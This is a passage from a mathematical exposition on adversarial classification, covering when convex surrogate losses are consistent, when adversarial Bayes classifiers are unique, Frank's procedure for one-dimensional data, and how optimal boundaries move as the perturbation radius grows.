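The scores outside T have the right signs, because under a consistent loss every optimal score has the sign of the more likely label. Each fₙ therefore predicts +1 exactly on B, so its adversarial error is Rᵋ(B), which is above the minimum.

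We still need to show that the surrogate risk tends to its optimum. Let f₀ be the function that equals zero on T and agrees with fₙ elsewhere. f₀ never decreases as η̂ increases, so within any ball f₀ is lowest where η̂ is lowest. The fixed attack sends +1 examples to points where η̂ is lowest and −1 examples to points where η̂ is highest. An adversary who sees f₀ therefore can't cause more loss than the fixed attack does, so G = 0 in the notation of the previous section. Since f₀ also takes a best score at almost every attacked point, E = 0. So f₀ minimises the adversarial surrogate risk.

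Now compare fₙ with f₀ on the ball around a single example. If the ball does not meet T, the scores in it are the same. If it does meet T, the worst loss of f₀ in the ball is already at least φ(0), and the new scores on T have a loss of at most φ(−1/n). The worst loss therefore rises by at most φ(−1/n) − φ(0). Averaging over all examples gives

Rφᵋ(fₙ) ≤ Rφᵋ(f₀) + φ(−1/n) − φ(0).

Since φ is continuous, the right-hand side tends to the lowest surrogate risk. The sequence minimises the surrogate risk but not the adversarial classification risk, which completes the proof.

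For losses such as the logistic loss, the best score is infinite where η̂ is 0 or 1, but capping all scores at n and −n keeps them finite. The cap doesn't change the sign of any score and adds at most φ(n) to the risk, and φ(n) also tends to zero as n grows.

### Where convexity and the density matter

The proof uses convexity only to ensure that a score of zero minimizes the expected loss when both classes are equally likely, that is, C∗φ(1/2) = φ(0). The construction therefore also works for non-convex losses that satisfy this condition.

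The construction fails for the losses that Frank and Niles-Weed proved consistent for every distribution, which have C∗φ(1/2) < φ(0). For example, the average ρ-margin loss at a tie is 1/2 with a score of ρ or −ρ, but 1 with a score of zero. In the step example with ε < 1/3 and scores of ±ρ outside the middle, the function with the stripe has an excess surrogate risk of at least 3ε/4, however small its scores in the middle. This is as large as its excess error, so the problem would show up in training with this loss.

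The density is needed only to find a bad set B. Without a density, two optimal classifiers can have different class errors and still be equivalent up to degeneracy. In the earlier example, there is a point mass of probability a at −ε (label −1) and another at ε (label +1), and the rest of each class is spread out beyond its point mass. T is then the single point 0, and both ways of labelling it are optimal, so no bad B lies between the minimal and maximal classifiers.

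Convex losses are inconsistent for these data all the same, as the following functions show:

- −n for x < −1/n
- 1/n for −1/n ≤ x < 0
- −1/n at x = 0
- n for x > 0.

The adversary can move the −1 point mass to just left of 0 and the +1 point mass to 0, where the function gets both wrong. Its error is therefore at least 2a, while the best classifier has an error of a. Each point mass contributes aφ(−1/n) to the surrogate risk. The other examples contribute almost nothing when n is large, apart from the −1 examples within 1/n of −ε, whose share tends to zero. The surrogate risk therefore tends to 2aφ(0). No function can have a lower surrogate risk than this, because the adversary can always move both point masses to 0.

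The classifier in this example is unique up to degeneracy, so without a density uniqueness does not guarantee consistency.

### How large the failure can be

Write A₋ for the minimal classifier and A₊ for the maximal one, and let B be any set between them. B is contained in A₊, so under attack it gets no −1 example wrong that A₊ gets right. It contains A₋, so it gets no +1 example wrong that A₋ gets right. Therefore

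Rᵋ(B) ≤ P₀(A₊ᵋ) + P₁((A₋ᶜ)ᵋ) = min Rᵋ + [P₀(A₊ᵋ) − P₀(A₋ᵋ)].

The bracketed term is the difference between the largest and smallest class −1 errors among optimal classifiers. It also equals half the probability of a tie after the attack associated with η̂. In the step example with ε < 1/3, this attack is the one in the table, the difference is 3ε/4, and the stripe at −ε attains the bound.

No other minimising sequence of a convex surrogate can do worse in the limit. By the error count in the previous section, an adversary who sees such a sequence can cause errors only on the following examples, apart from a share that tends to zero:

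- +1 examples that the fixed attack moves to points where η* < 1/2 + r
- −1 examples that it moves to points where η* > 1/2 − r.

This holds for every r > 0. As r tends to zero, the probabilities of these two groups tend to P₁*(η* ≤ 1/2) and P₀*(η* ≥ 1/2). By the attacker's condition, these limits are the error of A₋ on class +1 and the error of A₊ on class −1, the same two terms as before.

For data with a density, some sequence always reaches the bound. If B labels the rational points of T as +1 and the other points of T as −1, it misclassifies every −1 example that A₊ misclassifies and every +1 example that A₋ misclassifies, except on a set of probability zero. The largest possible excess error in the limit therefore equals the spread in class −1 error and is the same for the hinge, logistic and exponential losses.

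The failure can appear abruptly as ε grows. For the two equally common Gaussians with means Δ apart, the spread is zero when ε < Δ/2 and 1/2 when ε ≥ Δ/2. Just below Δ/2, every minimising sequence reaches the lowest error, which is almost 1/2. At Δ/2, the lowest error is 1/2, but some minimising sequences get every example wrong. In the step example, the worst limiting error approaches 3/4 as ε rises towards 1/3, then jumps to 1 at ε = 1/3 because the optimal attack there turns all the data into ties.

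### When the classes almost balance

Frank calls the distributions for which convex losses fail "rather atypical". The step example partly supports this. Its inputs are ordinary, but its thresholds are equally good only because label +1 is exactly as likely on the right as label −1 is on the left.

Suppose the probability of label +1 on the right is 0.76 instead of 0.75, with ε = 0.1. Moving the threshold to the right now loses slightly more +1 examples than it saves −1 examples, so the threshold at −ε is better than the others. The same attack is still optimal, but η* in the middle is now slightly above 1/2. The optimal classifier is now unique up to degeneracy, and convex losses are consistent.

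The function with the stripe is still hard to tell from a good one by its hinge risk. With scores of −1 on the left, 1 on the right and tiny scores of both signs in the middle, its error under attack is 0.396, compared with a lowest possible error of 0.320. But its hinge risk is about 0.641, and the optimum is 0.640. Consistency rules this function out only once training brings the hinge risk to within about 0.001 of the optimum.

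## Which one-dimensional distributions and perturbation radii give uniqueness?

When the inputs are single numbers and have a density, Frank gives a procedure that finds every adversarial Bayes classifier, up to equivalence, at any radius ε. It usually leaves only a few sets, whose errors one can calculate and compare. If two of these sets share the lowest error and aren't equivalent, uniqueness fails, and the usual convex losses are inconsistent at that radius.

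### Short intervals are never needed

Adversarial Bayes classifiers can be very irregular, but Frank proved that if data on the line have a density, every such classifier is equivalent up to degeneracy to a union of disjoint open intervals in which every interval, and every gap between neighbouring intervals, is longer than 2ε. Frank calls such a set *regular*. The outermost intervals or gaps may be infinite, and the empty set ∅ and the whole line ℝ also count as regular.

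The reason is the same as in the central-interval example. At most one point in an interval of length 2ε or less stays inside it under every perturbation of size up to ε, so relabelling the interval does not increase the adversarial risk. Frank shows that all intervals and gaps this short are degenerate in an optimal classifier.

One more step makes the intervals and the gaps long at the same time. Removing all the short intervals from an optimal classifier leaves a smaller one, A₁, whose intervals are all long. Filling all the short gaps instead gives a larger one, A₂, whose gaps are all long. The region between A₁ and A₂ is degenerate, so we can label it as we like. We extend each interval of A₁ in both directions until it meets a gap of A₂, and label the rest −1. Each resulting interval contains an interval of A₁ and each gap contains a gap of A₂, so all of them are longer than 2ε.

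### Where the boundary can lie

Suppose a regular classifier is optimal and (a, b) is one of its intervals. The +1 examples between a + ε and b − ε are safe from attack, and the −1 examples between a − ε and b + ε are not.

Now move the left end a short distance h to the right. The +1 examples between a + ε and a + ε + h are no longer safe, but the −1 examples between a − ε and a − ε + h become safe. With p₀ and p₁ for the densities of the two classes, the error changes by about

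h [p₁(a + ε) − p₀(a − ε)].

If the bracket were not zero, moving a in one direction or the other would lower the error. The same argument applies to the right end, so

p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε) and p₀(b + ε) = p₁(b − ε).

At ε = 0, both equations put the boundary where the two classes are equally likely. When ε > 0, they relate the densities at two points 2ε apart, because a small shift in the boundary affects only the examples at distance ε on either side of it.

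These first-order conditions also hold where the error is at a local maximum. To be at a minimum, the classifier must satisfy the second-order conditions as well:

p₁′(a + ε) ≥ p₀′(a − ε) and p₀′(b + ε) ≥ p₁′(b − ε).

The derivation needs a regular set because, if (a, b) were shorter than 2ε, the adversary could already cause every +1 example near it to be misclassified, and moving the endpoint a slightly would not change the error on class +1. García Trillos and Murray earlier showed that some optimal classifier satisfies the first-order conditions when ε is small enough, for smooth densities that cross at finitely many points and have different slopes at each crossing. The regularity theorem removes the restriction to small ε.

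### The procedure

Frank's procedure has four steps:

1. Find all the points that satisfy the conditions for a left end a, and all those that satisfy the conditions for a right end b.
2. Form every regular set with ends among these points, including ∅ and ℝ.
3. Work out which of these sets would be equivalent up to degeneracy if they were optimal.
4. Calculate the adversarial risk of one set from each group. The sets with the lowest risk represent all the adversarial Bayes classifiers.

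The conditions apply only where the densities are continuous or differentiable at the shifted points. If a density jumps, the points at distance ε from the jump are also candidates.

When the data fill a bounded interval, Frank shows that we can ignore label changes within ε of its edges. Suppose the data start at ℓ and the classifier changes from −1 to +1 at some a ≤ ℓ + ε. An adversary can then move every −1 example to the left of a, except at most one point, to a +1 label, so using the −1 label there doesn't reduce the adversarial error. The remaining label changes are more than 2ε apart and lie in a stretch of length L − 2ε, where L is the length of the data interval, so there are fewer than L/(2ε) of them. On [−1, 1] with ε = 0.3, an optimal classifier needs at most three label changes, and when ε ≥ 1 it needs none.

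A test of uniqueness has to find all the optimal classifiers, and this procedure does. Pydi and Jog matched a classifier with an attack for any pair of equally likely Gaussians on the line, but that method finds only one optimal classifier.

### Gaussians with the same mean

Suppose both classes are centred at zero. Class +1 has total probability λ and standard deviation σ₁, and class −1 has standard deviation σ₀ > σ₁. Suppose also that λ/σ₁ > (1 − λ)/σ₀, so that p₁ has the higher peak. Without an adversary, the best classifier predicts +1 in an interval around zero.

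Taking logarithms in p₀(b + ε) = p₁(b − ε) gives a quadratic equation for b. The second-order condition rules out the smaller root. The larger one is

b(ε) = [ε(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₀²) + √(4ε²/(σ₀²σ₁²) − 2(1/σ₁² − 1/σ₀²) k)] / (1/σ₁² − 1/σ₀²),

where k = log((1 − λ)σ₁/(λσ₀)), which is negative. By symmetry, the only possible left end is −b(ε). That leaves five candidates: ∅, ℝ, the half-lines (−∞, b) and (−b, ∞), and the interval (−b, b).

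The interval beats ℝ at every radius. Their errors differ by

Rᵋ(ℝ) − Rᵋ((−b, b)) = 2 ∫ [p₀(x + ε) − p₁(x − ε)] dx,

with the integral running from b to infinity, and the integrand is positive for every x > b. Each half-line has an error halfway between those of ℝ and the interval. When the classes are equally common, ∅ has the same error as ℝ. The interval is then the only optimal candidate, so the classifier is unique up to degeneracy for every ε.

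With σ₀ = 2, σ₁ = 1 and equal weights, b(ε) = (1.25ε + √(ε² + 1.04))/0.75.

| ε | Boundary b(ε) | Lowest error under attack | Ordinary error of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| 0.25 | 1.82 | 0.408 | 0.353 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 0.455 | 0.389 |
| 1 | 3.57 | 0.494 | 0.463 |

At ε = 0.5 the boundary has moved by almost 1, which is almost twice ε. It always moves by more than ε here, because both densities fall with distance from zero. If the boundary had moved by exactly ε from its original position b₀, moving it slightly further would protect +1 examples near b₀ from the adversary and expose −1 examples near b₀ + 2ε. The two densities are equal at b₀, and p₀ is lower at b₀ + 2ε, so the further move would reduce the adversarial error.

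The optimal classifier is unique at every radius, but it doesn't stay useful as the radius grows. It beats a constant prediction by 0.6 percentage points at ε = 1 and by less than 0.001 percentage points at ε = 2.

Frank states the result for all weights that give p₁ the higher peak, but the comparison with ∅ in the proof assumes equal weights. The conclusion still holds when +1 is the more common label, since ∅ is then worse than ℝ. It fails when +1 is the rarer label, because the error of the interval tends to 1 − λ as ε grows, while ∅ has the smaller error λ. For λ = 0.4 and the same standard deviations, the interval has the smaller error below ε ≈ 0.106, and ∅ has the smaller error above it. At that one radius both have an error of 0.4, so uniqueness fails.

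### Linear densities

Frank also gives an example where uniqueness fails at a single radius that we can calculate exactly. On [−1, 1], let

p₀(x) = (1 + x)/6 and p₁(x) = (1 − x)/3.

Class −1 makes up a third of the data and becomes more common as x increases, while class +1 makes up two thirds and becomes less common. The densities cross at x = 1/3.

For a right end, the first-order condition is (1 + b + ε)/6 = (1 − b + ε)/3, which gives b = (1 + ε)/3. For a left end, it gives a = (1 − ε)/3. The slopes are p₀′ = 1/6 and p₁′ = −1/3, so b satisfies the second-order condition and a does not. A classifier that switches from −1 to +1 at a is at a local maximum of the error, because it predicts +1 on the side where +1 becomes rarer.

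The remaining candidates for ε < 1/2 are ∅, ℝ and the half-line (−∞, b). The constant classifiers have errors of 2/3 and 1/3. The half-line loses the +1 examples to the right of b − ε and the −1 examples to the left of b + ε:

class +1: (1 − b + ε)²/6 = (2/27)(1 + ε)²,

class −1: (1 + b + ε)²/12 = (4/27)(1 + ε)².

Its total error is (2/9)(1 + ε)², which rises from 2/9 at ε = 0 and reaches 1/3 when

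ε = √(3/2) − 1 ≈ 0.225.

Below this radius the half-line is the only optimal candidate, and above it ℝ is. At radii larger than those for which we listed candidates, ℝ remains the only optimal classifier up to equivalence. This is because any classifier with an error of 1/3 at such a radius would have an error of at most 1/3 at ε = 0.3, where ℝ is the only optimal classifier up to equivalence.

At the critical radius, the half-line gets 2/9 of all examples wrong on class −1 and ℝ gets 1/3 wrong, so the two are not equivalent. By the bound in the previous section, this difference of 1/9 is also the largest excess error that a minimising sequence of a convex loss can have in the limit. The failure occurs only at this value of ε, where in the worst case the error tends to 4/9 although 1/3 is achievable.

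### When can an interval take either label?

We can't determine uniqueness by comparing candidates unless we also know which of them are equivalent. Which candidates are equivalent depends on how large degenerate sets can be.

As mentioned earlier, a degenerate interval inside the support of the data (the region where inputs occur) can be at most 2ε long. To prove this, suppose such an interval D is longer than 2ε. The adversary can't move inputs near the middle of D outside it. So if D is labelled +1 throughout, the classifier misclassifies all the −1 examples near the middle under attack, and if D is labelled −1 throughout, it misclassifies none of them. Equivalent classifiers misclassify the same −1 examples under attack, up to probability zero, so D can be degenerate only if there are no −1 examples near its middle. The same argument with the labels exchanged shows that there can be no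 +1 examples there either. This is impossible because D lies inside the support.

The result is much stronger when the support is an interval and the labels are noisy everywhere, meaning that η is strictly between 0 and 1 at almost every input. Then no interval within the data's reach is degenerate. To see why, take a degenerate interval [c, d] that is as long as possible and lies well inside the support. Frank shows that the classifier gives a single label to the stretch of length ε on each side of it. Two cases cover the rest, up to exchanging labels or directions:

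- **Both neighbouring stretches have label +1.** Labelling [c, d] −1 protects no −1 examples, since the interval is too short, but it exposes every +1 example between c − ε and d + ε. The change can be free only if there are no such examples.
- **The left stretch has label +1 and the right one −1.** Compared with labelling [c, d] +1 throughout, mixing the labels finely exposes the +1 examples between c − ε and d − ε. Again there can be none.

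In both cases η is zero on an interval containing data, which contradicts the noise assumption. Equivalent regular sets can therefore differ only in the labels of boundary points and of points that no example can reach. If two regular sets that differ in any other way tie in step 4, uniqueness fails.

The central-interval example shows that the noise matters: its support is an interval, but its labels are certain, and it has a degenerate interval full of data. Another example from Frank shows that gaps in the support matter too. The data form three blocks of width ε, separated by gaps of width ε, with these shares of the total:

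| Label | Left block | Middle block | Right block |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 8/25 | 1/25 | 2/25 |
| −1 | 2/25 | 4/25 | 8/25 |

An optimal classifier predicts +1 to the left of the middle block and −1 everywhere else. A perturbation can move any example in the middle block into the +1 region on its left or the −1 region on its right, whatever the classifier predicts within the block. Examples in the outer blocks can't reach the middle block, except from their inner edges. The prediction on the middle block therefore doesn't affect the error, although one in five of the block's examples is labelled +1. The error is always 9/25, made up of the whole middle block (5/25), the −1 examples on the left (2/25) and the +1 examples on the right (2/25).

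### A stronger adversary never adds intervals

The adversary can attack data near each change of label, so one would expect a stronger adversary to force simpler classifiers. Frank proved that if the support of the data is an interval and the labels are noisy everywhere, the optimal regular classifier never gains intervals of either label within ε of the support as ε grows.

This is because an interval worth having at a large radius is worth even more at a small one. Let (a, b) be a +1 interval of an optimal classifier at radius ε₂. It protects the +1 examples between a + ε₂ and b − ε₂ and exposes the −1 examples between a − ε₂ and b + ε₂. Since the classifier is optimal, the protected examples have at least as much probability as the exposed ones.

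Suppose that, at a smaller radius ε₁, an optimal classifier labelled all of (a, b) −1. We could add to it the shorter +1 interval from a + (ε₂ − ε₁) to b − (ε₂ − ε₁). At radius ε₁, this interval protects the same +1 examples as (a, b) does at radius ε₂, but it exposes fewer −1 examples, only those between a + ε₂ − 2ε₁ and b − ε₂ + 2ε₁. Adding it would therefore lower the error, which contradicts the classifier's optimality.

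Every +1 interval at the larger radius therefore overlaps a +1 interval at the smaller radius. The same argument with the labels exchanged shows that a +1 interval at the smaller radius can't overlap two at the larger radius, because it would contain the gap between them. So the number of intervals cannot grow. The argument covers every case except when both constant classifiers are already optimal at the smaller radius. They then remain optimal at every larger radius, so no count is needed.

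So once we know the optimal classifier at one radius, we can discard any candidate at a larger radius that has more intervals, without calculating the candidate's error.

### How far the boundary moves

The boundary moves farther for the equal-mean Gaussians than in Frank's other worked examples, where the adversarial boundary can always be chosen within ε of the ordinary one.

For some distributions this has to happen. If the inputs are uniform on an interval and η is continuous, the first-order condition becomes η(a + ε) = 1 − η(a − ε). One of these two values of η is then at least 1/2 and the other at most 1/2, so η must equal 1/2 somewhere within ε of a. Frank proves that if the labels have no noise and the inputs have a continuous, positive density on an interval, the boundary is likewise within ε of a point where the true label changes.

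When the boundary moves this little, robustness costs little ordinary accuracy. If the ordinary and the robust classifier both consist of M intervals, corresponding ends are within ε of each other, and neither density exceeds K, then their ordinary errors differ by at most 2MKε. There are 2M ends, and moving each one by up to ε changes the error by at most Kε. (Frank states the bound as 4MKε.)

More generally, suppose one density rises and the other falls throughout a region around a point where they cross. Frank shows that the first-order conditions then have a solution within ε of the crossing, as long as ε is at most half the distance from the crossing to the edge of that region. This covers two Gaussians with equal variances but unequal weights, though only for small ε. If the means are 2 apart, the standard deviations are 1 and 40% of examples are labelled +1, the ordinary boundary is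 0.20 from the midpoint between the means, towards the mean of class +1. At ε = 0.5 the boundary is 0.41 from the midpoint, but at ε = 0.9 it is 2.03 away, so it has moved by about twice ε.

### At which radii does uniqueness fail?

Frank observes that uniqueness often fails at only a few values of ε when one class is more common than the other, and leaves the explanation as an open question. Part of the explanation is that a constant classifier's error doesn't depend on ε, while any other classifier's error rises strictly with ε as long as there is data at distance ε from its boundary on both sides. A constant classifier's error can therefore equal the lowest error among the other classifiers at only one radius.

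If the classes are equally common, both constant classifiers have an error of 1/2, so they become optimal at the same radius, and uniqueness fails at that radius and every larger one. If one class is more common, only one constant classifier can become optimal, and it is then the unique optimal classifier at every larger radius.

For the Gaussians with equal variances, uniqueness fails for every ε of at least half the distance between the means when the two classes are equally common. With unequal weights, the classifier is unique at every radius. Below half the distance, shifting the means towards each other is still an optimal attack, and it creates ties only on a hyperplane. From half the distance on, the adversary can make the two classes coincide, but η* then equals the share of +1 examples, which is not 1/2.

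This argument does not cover ties between two classifiers that both have a boundary. Such ties can last over a whole range of radii if the densities are flat. In the step example, every threshold between −ε and ε satisfies the first-order condition. If the probability of label +1 on the right is raised from 0.75 to 0.76, the threshold at −ε has a lower error than every other threshold. Its error is 0.245 + 0.75ε, and the error of ℝ is 0.495, so the two tie only at ε = 1/3. Uniqueness then fails only at that radius, instead of at every radius.

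The table lists the examples that have a density, for ε > 0. The two-block row covers both the certain-label and noisy-label versions described earlier. When ε exceeds δ, the adversary can bring points from the two blocks together, and the thresholds near the midpoint tie, as in the step example.

| Data | Unique up to degeneracy | Not unique | What ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical, equally common classes | never | every ε | ∅ and ℝ |
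| Gaussians with equal variances, means Δ apart, equally common | ε < Δ/2 | ε ≥ Δ/2 | The constant classifiers, joined at Δ/2 by the half-space |
| The same Gaussians, one class more common | every ε | never | – |
| Gaussians with equal means, σ₀ = 2, σ₁ = 1, equally common | every ε | never | – |
| The same Gaussians, 40% labelled +1 | every other ε | ε ≈ 0.106 | (−b, b) and ∅ |
| Linear densities | every other ε | ε = √(3/2) − 1 | (−∞, b) and ℝ |
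| Step from 1/4 to 3/4 | never | every ε | All thresholds from −ε to ε, up to ε = 1/3; ∅ and ℝ from then on |
| Step from 1/4 to 0.76 | every other ε | ε = 1/3 | The threshold at −ε and ℝ |
| Two blocks 2δ apart | ε ≤ δ | ε > δ | Thresholds near the midpoint, and later ∅ and ℝ |
| Central interval | every ε | never | – |

In the central-interval example, the optimal classifier changes at ε = 1/8, but uniqueness still holds. At that radius, the classifier that predicts −1 in the middle and the one that predicts +1 everywhere have the same adversarial risk, as the half-line and ℝ do at the corresponding radius in the linear example. Here, however, the middle interval has shrunk to a length of exactly 2ε and is degenerate, so the two classifiers are equivalent. By Frank's consistency theorem, the usual convex losses therefore stay consistent as ε passes 1/8, whereas with the linear densities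 they are not consistent at the radius where the optimal classifier changes.

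## How common is uniqueness in higher dimensions?

On the line, the boundary of a classifier is a set of points, and Frank's procedure finds the few places where they can lie. In two or more dimensions, the boundary is a curve or a surface, and no known procedure lists all the optimal ones. A well-chosen attack can still settle whether uniqueness holds in individual cases, as it did for Gaussians that share a covariance matrix. For other data, the most general result available is that, at any fixed radius, if the data have a density, uniqueness fails for at most countably many values of the share of examples in each class.

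### What carries over from the line

In any dimension, the labels of regions too small to hold an ε-ball don't matter. If A is an optimal classifier, restricting the label +1 to the closed ε-balls that lie inside A doesn't raise the adversarial risk, as on the line, so the smaller classifier is also optimal. For data with a density, Frank shows that the two classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy. Every adversarial Bayes classifier is then equivalent to a union of ε-balls. By the same argument with the labels exchanged, it is also equivalent to a classifier whose −1 region is a union of ε-balls.

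On the line, one classifier can have both properties at once, which makes it possible to move a boundary point and calculate the change in error. In the plane, having both can be impossible, as Bungert and colleagues show with their four point masses at (±ε, ±ε), where diagonally opposite corners share a label. The ε-balls around neighbouring corners touch, leaving a four-sided gap in the middle. If the centre of the gap has label +1, the +1 region there has to pass between the two −1 balls, which are only 2(√2 − 1)ε ≈ 0.83ε apart. An ε-ball is 2ε wide and doesn't fit, so some boundary points have no ε-ball touching them from the +1 side. If the centre has label −1, the same problem arises on the −1 side.

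Point masses have no density, but replacing them with discs of radius ε/10 centred at (±1.1ε, ±1.1ε) gives the same geometry, with a passage 0.91ε wide.

Still, for Euclidean distance, Bungert and colleagues prove that some optimal classifier always has a boundary that is locally the graph of a differentiable function whose slope varies continuously. There may be no bound on how sharply the boundary bends, but this roughness does not by itself prevent uniqueness, which holds in the four-corner example.

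Smooth boundaries are hard to list as well. García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, derived the counterpart of the first-order condition for Euclidean distance. Let ν be the unit normal pointing out of the +1 region at a boundary point x, and let κ₁, …, κ_{d−1} be the principal curvatures there, which are positive for a ball. If the boundary is smooth and bends gently enough compared with ε, then

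p₁(x − εν) · ∏(1 − εκᵢ) = p₀(x + εν) · ∏(1 + εκᵢ).

The products account for differences in surface area. For a ball, the surface at depth ε inside the boundary is smaller than the boundary, and the surface at distance ε outside is larger. Moving the boundary outward therefore protects fewer +1 examples from attack than it would if the boundary were flat, and makes more −1 examples vulnerable.

For example, take two equally common Gaussian classes in the plane with the same centre and standard deviations 1 (label +1) and 2 (label −1). Without an adversary, the best classifier predicts +1 on a disc of radius 1.92. At ε = 0.25, the condition holds for a disc of radius 2.21. Without the curvature factors, the radius would be 2.37.

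In one dimension, one can solve the condition for each boundary point separately. In higher dimensions, the condition involves the boundary's curvature, which depends on how neighbouring points are arranged, so one has to solve for an entire surface and there is no short list of candidates to compare.

### Varying the share of each class

The equal-class-error test does not require such a list. For data with a density and ε > 0, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique exactly when all optimal classifiers have the same error on class −1. A statement about almost all class shares then follows in a few lines.

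Fix the distribution of inputs within each class, Q₀ for label −1 and Q₁ for label +1, and let λ be the share of examples labelled +1. For a classifier A, let e₀(A) = Q₀(Aᵋ) and e₁(A) = Q₁((Aᶜ)ᵋ) be the fractions of each class that it gets wrong under attack. These fractions don't depend on λ, and

Rᵋ(A) = λe₁(A) + (1 − λ)e₀(A).

The risk of each classifier A is a straight line in λ with slope e₁(A) − e₀(A). The lowest risk V(λ) is the minimum of these lines, so it is concave.

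Suppose that at some λ strictly between 0 and 1, two optimal classifiers have different errors on class −1. Their total errors are equal, so the one with the larger e₀ has the smaller e₁, and the two lines have different slopes. V lies on or below both lines and meets both at λ, so it has a kink there. A concave function has at most countably many kinks, because its slope drops at each one, the ranges of slope it skips don't overlap, and each range contains a rational number.

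At every other share, all optimal classifiers have the same class errors. So if Q₀ and Q₁ have densities, then for any ε > 0 the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy at all but countably many shares λ. By Frank's theorem, the usual convex losses are consistent wherever this uniqueness holds. The argument works in every dimension and for every norm, without assumptions about the shape of the boundary.

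Pydi and Jog also interpret V(λ) as the largest amount of class +1 that one can pair with class −1, using only pairs of points at most 2ε apart. This extends the pairing formula for equally common classes to the case where one class is more common and some of it must stay unpaired.

Uniqueness also fails at every kink. Suppose a sequence of shares increases to λ, with an optimal classifier for each share. By the union and intersection inequality, the union of an optimal classifier for a smaller share and one for a larger share is optimal for the larger share. We can therefore choose the classifiers so that each contains the previous one. Their union is optimal at λ, and its line has the slope of V just to the left of λ. Similarly, shares that decrease to λ give an optimal classifier whose line has the slope of V just to the right. At a kink these slopes differ, so the two classifiers have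 different class errors.

At a kink, the slope of V drops by Δ/(λ(1 − λ)), where Δ is the gap between the largest and smallest class −1 errors among the optimal classifiers, measured as a share of all data. Δ is also the largest excess error that a minimising sequence of a convex loss can have in the limit, so the size of the kink measures how badly a convex loss can fail.

All slopes lie between −1 and 1, so the drops add up to at most 2. Each drop is at least 4Δ, so the worst excess errors add up to at most 1/2 over all the exceptional shares. At any given radius, a convex loss can therefore end up 5 percentage points or more above the optimum at no more than ten shares.

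If the two classes have identical distributions, then V(λ) = min(λ, 1 − λ), and its only kink, at λ = 1/2, accounts for all of this allowance. The excess error there can reach 1/2.

### The step example as an exceptional share

In the step example, where the probability of label +1 jumps from 1/4 to 3/4 at zero, the two classes are equally common and uniqueness fails at every radius. If we keep the distributions within each class and change only λ, then for ε < 1/3

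V(λ) = min{λ, 1 − λ, 1/4 + (3ε/2) · min(λ, 1 − λ)}.

The terms λ and 1 − λ are the errors of the two constant classifiers. The last term belongs to the threshold at ε when λ is below 1/2 and to the threshold at −ε when λ is above 1/2. This function has three kinks. At ε = 0.1 they are:

| Share of +1 examples | What ties | Lowest error under attack | Largest excess error in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
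| 0.294 | ∅ and (ε, ∞) | 0.294 | 0.176 |
| 0.5 | All thresholds from −ε to ε | 0.325 | 0.075 |
| 0.706 | (−ε, ∞) and ℝ | 0.294 | 0.176 |

The original example is exactly at the middle kink. Any small change in the share makes the classifier unique, but close to the kink, the training loss still barely separates good functions from bad ones.

No similar statement holds for the radius. With λ = 1/2, uniqueness in this example fails for every ε > 0, an uncountable set. The argument for shares does not apply to the radius because the error of a fixed classifier is not linear in ε.

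A weaker result still holds for almost every share, namely that the radii at which uniqueness fails have total length zero. This follows from Fubini's theorem, because the exceptional shares at each radius are countable and so the exceptional pairs (λ, ε) have zero area in the plane. In the step example, the outer kinks lie at 1/(4 − 6ε) and 1 − 1/(4 − 6ε). They move as ε grows, so a fixed share other than 1/2 coincides with one of them at most once. With λ = 0.4, uniqueness fails only at ε = 0.25. This fits Frank's observation that uniqueness often fails at only a few radii when one class is more common than the other.

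A result that holds for almost every share can still fail at a share that matters. People often balance data sets on purpose, so λ = 1/2 comes up far more often than it would by chance.

### Small perturbation radii

Small radii matter most in practice, since an adversarial example is supposed to look like the original. Frank writes that "one would hope" for uniqueness at small ε when the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique and the data are regular enough, but leaves the question open.

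García Trillos and Murray approach small radii by following the boundary as ε grows from zero. Let p = p₀ + p₁, and write ∂ν for the derivative in the outward direction. At ε = 0, the boundary starts to move outward at speed

(∂ν p + p · (κ₁ + … + κ_{d−1})) / ∂ν(p₁ − p₀).

The denominator is negative because label −1 becomes the more likely label as one leaves the +1 region. The curvature term therefore pulls bulges in and fills dents, much as surface tension does. In one dimension, García Trillos and Murray used this moving boundary to obtain an optimal classifier for small ε. In higher dimensions, their proof of optimality assumes that the equation of motion has smooth solutions. Neither result rules out other optimal classifiers.

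A result from October 2026 covers all the optimal classifiers at once. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, assume that the Bayes classifier is non-degenerate. This means that the densities are continuous, their sum is positive everywhere, and near the boundary their difference grows at least in proportion to the distance from it. Within any bounded region, every adversarial Bayes classifier then lies within a constant times √ε of the ordinary one if the ordinary boundary may have corners, and within a constant times ε if it is smoother. Distance here means the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. (Their adversary moves inputs by strictly less than ε, but for data with a density this leaves the risk unchanged.)

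An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which is weak in high dimensions. Ignoring constants, it equals 0.96 for d = 100 and ε = 0.01, while √ε is 0.1.

If an optimal classifier protects +1 examples at a point a distance D outside the ordinary +1 region, the proof relabels a ball of radius r + ε around that point as −1. The −1 examples within r of the centre that the old classifier got wrong under attack become safe, and the +1 examples that become exposed all lie within r + 2ε of the centre. The larger ball has about 1 + 2dε/r times the volume of the smaller one, but label −1 is more common in this area by an amount proportional to D. Relabelling therefore lowers the error unless D is at most of order dε/r. If the ordinary boundary has corners, r can only be about D/2, so D is at most of order √(dε). Next to a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed size fits, so D is at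 most of order dε.

At a corner, √ε is the right order. In the plane, cutting off a corner to a depth s mislabels an area of about s², where the densities differ by about s, so the ordinary error rises by about s³. The cut also shortens the boundary by about s, which reduces the error from attacks by about εs. The cut therefore lowers the total error until s reaches about √ε.

Morris and colleagues also prove that optimal classifiers computed from a finite sample obey the same bounds if the sample is very large. Even the √ε bound requires a sample size that grows roughly like ε^(−3d/2), which is 10¹⁵ when d = 10 and ε = 0.1.

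### Why closeness is not yet uniqueness

Two optimal classifiers can both lie within ε of the Bayes classifier without being equivalent. In the step example, all the thresholds between −ε and ε are this close to the ordinary boundary at 0, and no two of them are equivalent. The densities in that example jump, so it fails the non-degeneracy condition above and doesn't settle whether smoothness rules such cases out.

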